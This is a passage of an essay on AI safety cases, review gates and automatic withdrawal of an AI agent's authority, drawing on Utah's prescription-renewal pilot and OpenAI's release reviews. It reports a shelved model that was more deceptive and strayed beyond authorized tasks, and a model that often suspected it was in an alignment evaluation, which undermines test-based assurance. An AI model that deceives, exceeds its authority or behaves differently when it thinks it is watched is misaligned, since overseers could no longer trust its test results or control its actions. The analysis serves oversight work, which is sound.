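Safety cases have a poor record when the people writing them already believe the system is safe. In 2006, a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire in the air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that preparing the Nimrod's safety case was a chance to discover the danger, but the people who wrote it assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the work as paperwork. A reviewer who gains nothing from approval and looks for reasons the claim might be false is therefore as important as the document.

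OpenAI introduced safety cases for its most advanced models in November 2026. *Managing frontier AI risk* describes reviews before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. Like Utah's phases, these steps let a company collect evidence while few people depend on the system. OpenAI's earlier rules focused more on release. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* barred the company from deploying a model with "High" capabilities until it had sufficiently reduced the risks. It also required safeguards during development, but only at the "Critical" level.

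A review means little unless it sometimes ends in refusal. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety work at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model does what its developers and users intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorized tasks. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns for stronger nonprofit control of OpenAI, cites testimony that on two earlier occasions the board's safety committee formally asked for a model to be delayed.

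These decisions show that bad test results can stop a release at OpenAI, even when a delay is expensive, but outsiders can't tell from them how bad the results have to be. A regulator that wanted to rely on such reviews would need to see the passing standard before the tests. Utah set one in advance for Legion.

### When the evidence lapses

Evidence can stop supporting a system's authority even if every test was sound. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* distinguishes between evidence that is no longer valid and evidence that is valid but no longer applies. For example, a trading agent may have passed its tests in calm markets. If prices become volatile, the agent is unchanged, but the tests no longer cover its situation. The proposed software would then automatically limit the agent to smaller trades, trades that a human approves, or recommendations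 only. It would restore the agent's authority when the evidence applied again.

An agent might queue an order just before its limit falls. To catch this, the design gives each state of the agent's authority a version number, and a final check rejects any order with an old number. The design is worked out, but the paper tests it only with a simulated broker, so there is little evidence yet from practice.

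Doctronic's pilot could have the same problem in a less obvious form. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of the company, told Fierce Healthcare that it could "tune the system" to approve more renewals because physicians had found many of its referrals too cautious. The extra approvals would come from cases the earlier version had sent to a physician. That version's record, however good, would contain no approvals of such cases, so physicians would need to review a new sample of them before the change took effect.

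Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, raises a broader version of this concern in her commentary *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). TechTarget reports that she warns of "scope creep," in which a vendor makes large changes to an accepted tool and those changes get less scrutiny than the original tool did.

The speed of withdrawal matters as well. Dykstra proposes measuring "invalidation latency," which is how long a system keeps relying on an assumption after it has stopped being true. Suppose researchers announce a dangerous interaction between two drugs on Monday and the renewal system receives the update on Friday. At 50 affected renewals a day, about 200 patients receive the combination in the meantime. A company can measure this delay in advance by changing an assumption in a test environment and timing the system's response.

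Authority is easier to withdraw when it expires by default. Utah's agreements last 12 months, the state can end one at any time, and an extension requires a new decision. Without an expiry date, someone has to notice a problem and take the blame for interrupting a useful service. Utah would also need physicians ready to take over before it switched the system off, since a patient who can't renew a blood thinner may have a stroke.

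### When a model recognizes the test

Relying on this evidence assumes that a system behaves in tests as it will in use. Unlike a pressure valve, a language model can sometimes tell whether it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

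The 3/*n* rule requires trials that resemble real use, so a model's suspicion that it is being tested undermines the rule, even without proof that the suspicion improved the model's behavior. Suppose a model completes 10,000 test tasks without a violation, which would normally bound its violation rate at 0.03%. If it suspected a test in 96% of them, only the other 400 show how it behaves when it suspects nothing, and those bound the rate at 0.75%, 25 times higher. Even that bound may be too low, because a model could suspect a test without mentioning it. Help Net Security reported in November that Mythos 5.2 voiced such suspicions more often than other recent Claude models, and that Anthropic says this makes its behavior in real use harder to predict.

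Because a model may recognize that it is being tested, developers can make tests more realistic by building them from records of actual work. Adding more tests of the same kind won't help, since the model may recognize those too. Developers can also check whether the model breaks rules more often when it shows no sign of suspecting a test. If it does, the average across all tests is misleading. Finding no such increase is reassuring only to the extent that the model's stated reasoning reveals its suspicions.

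Utah's first phase is a better alternative for some uses. The AI system there works on real patients' requests, and a physician holds back the result. It sees the same inputs it would see with more authority, so it has fewer clues that anyone is testing it. The refund shop could do this cheaply by letting its agent decide every refund for three months while employees continue to make the payments. That would not work for rare emergencies or attacks nobody has tried yet. For those, the shop would still need limits that hold whether or not the agent thinks someone is watching, such as the payment service's $500 cap.
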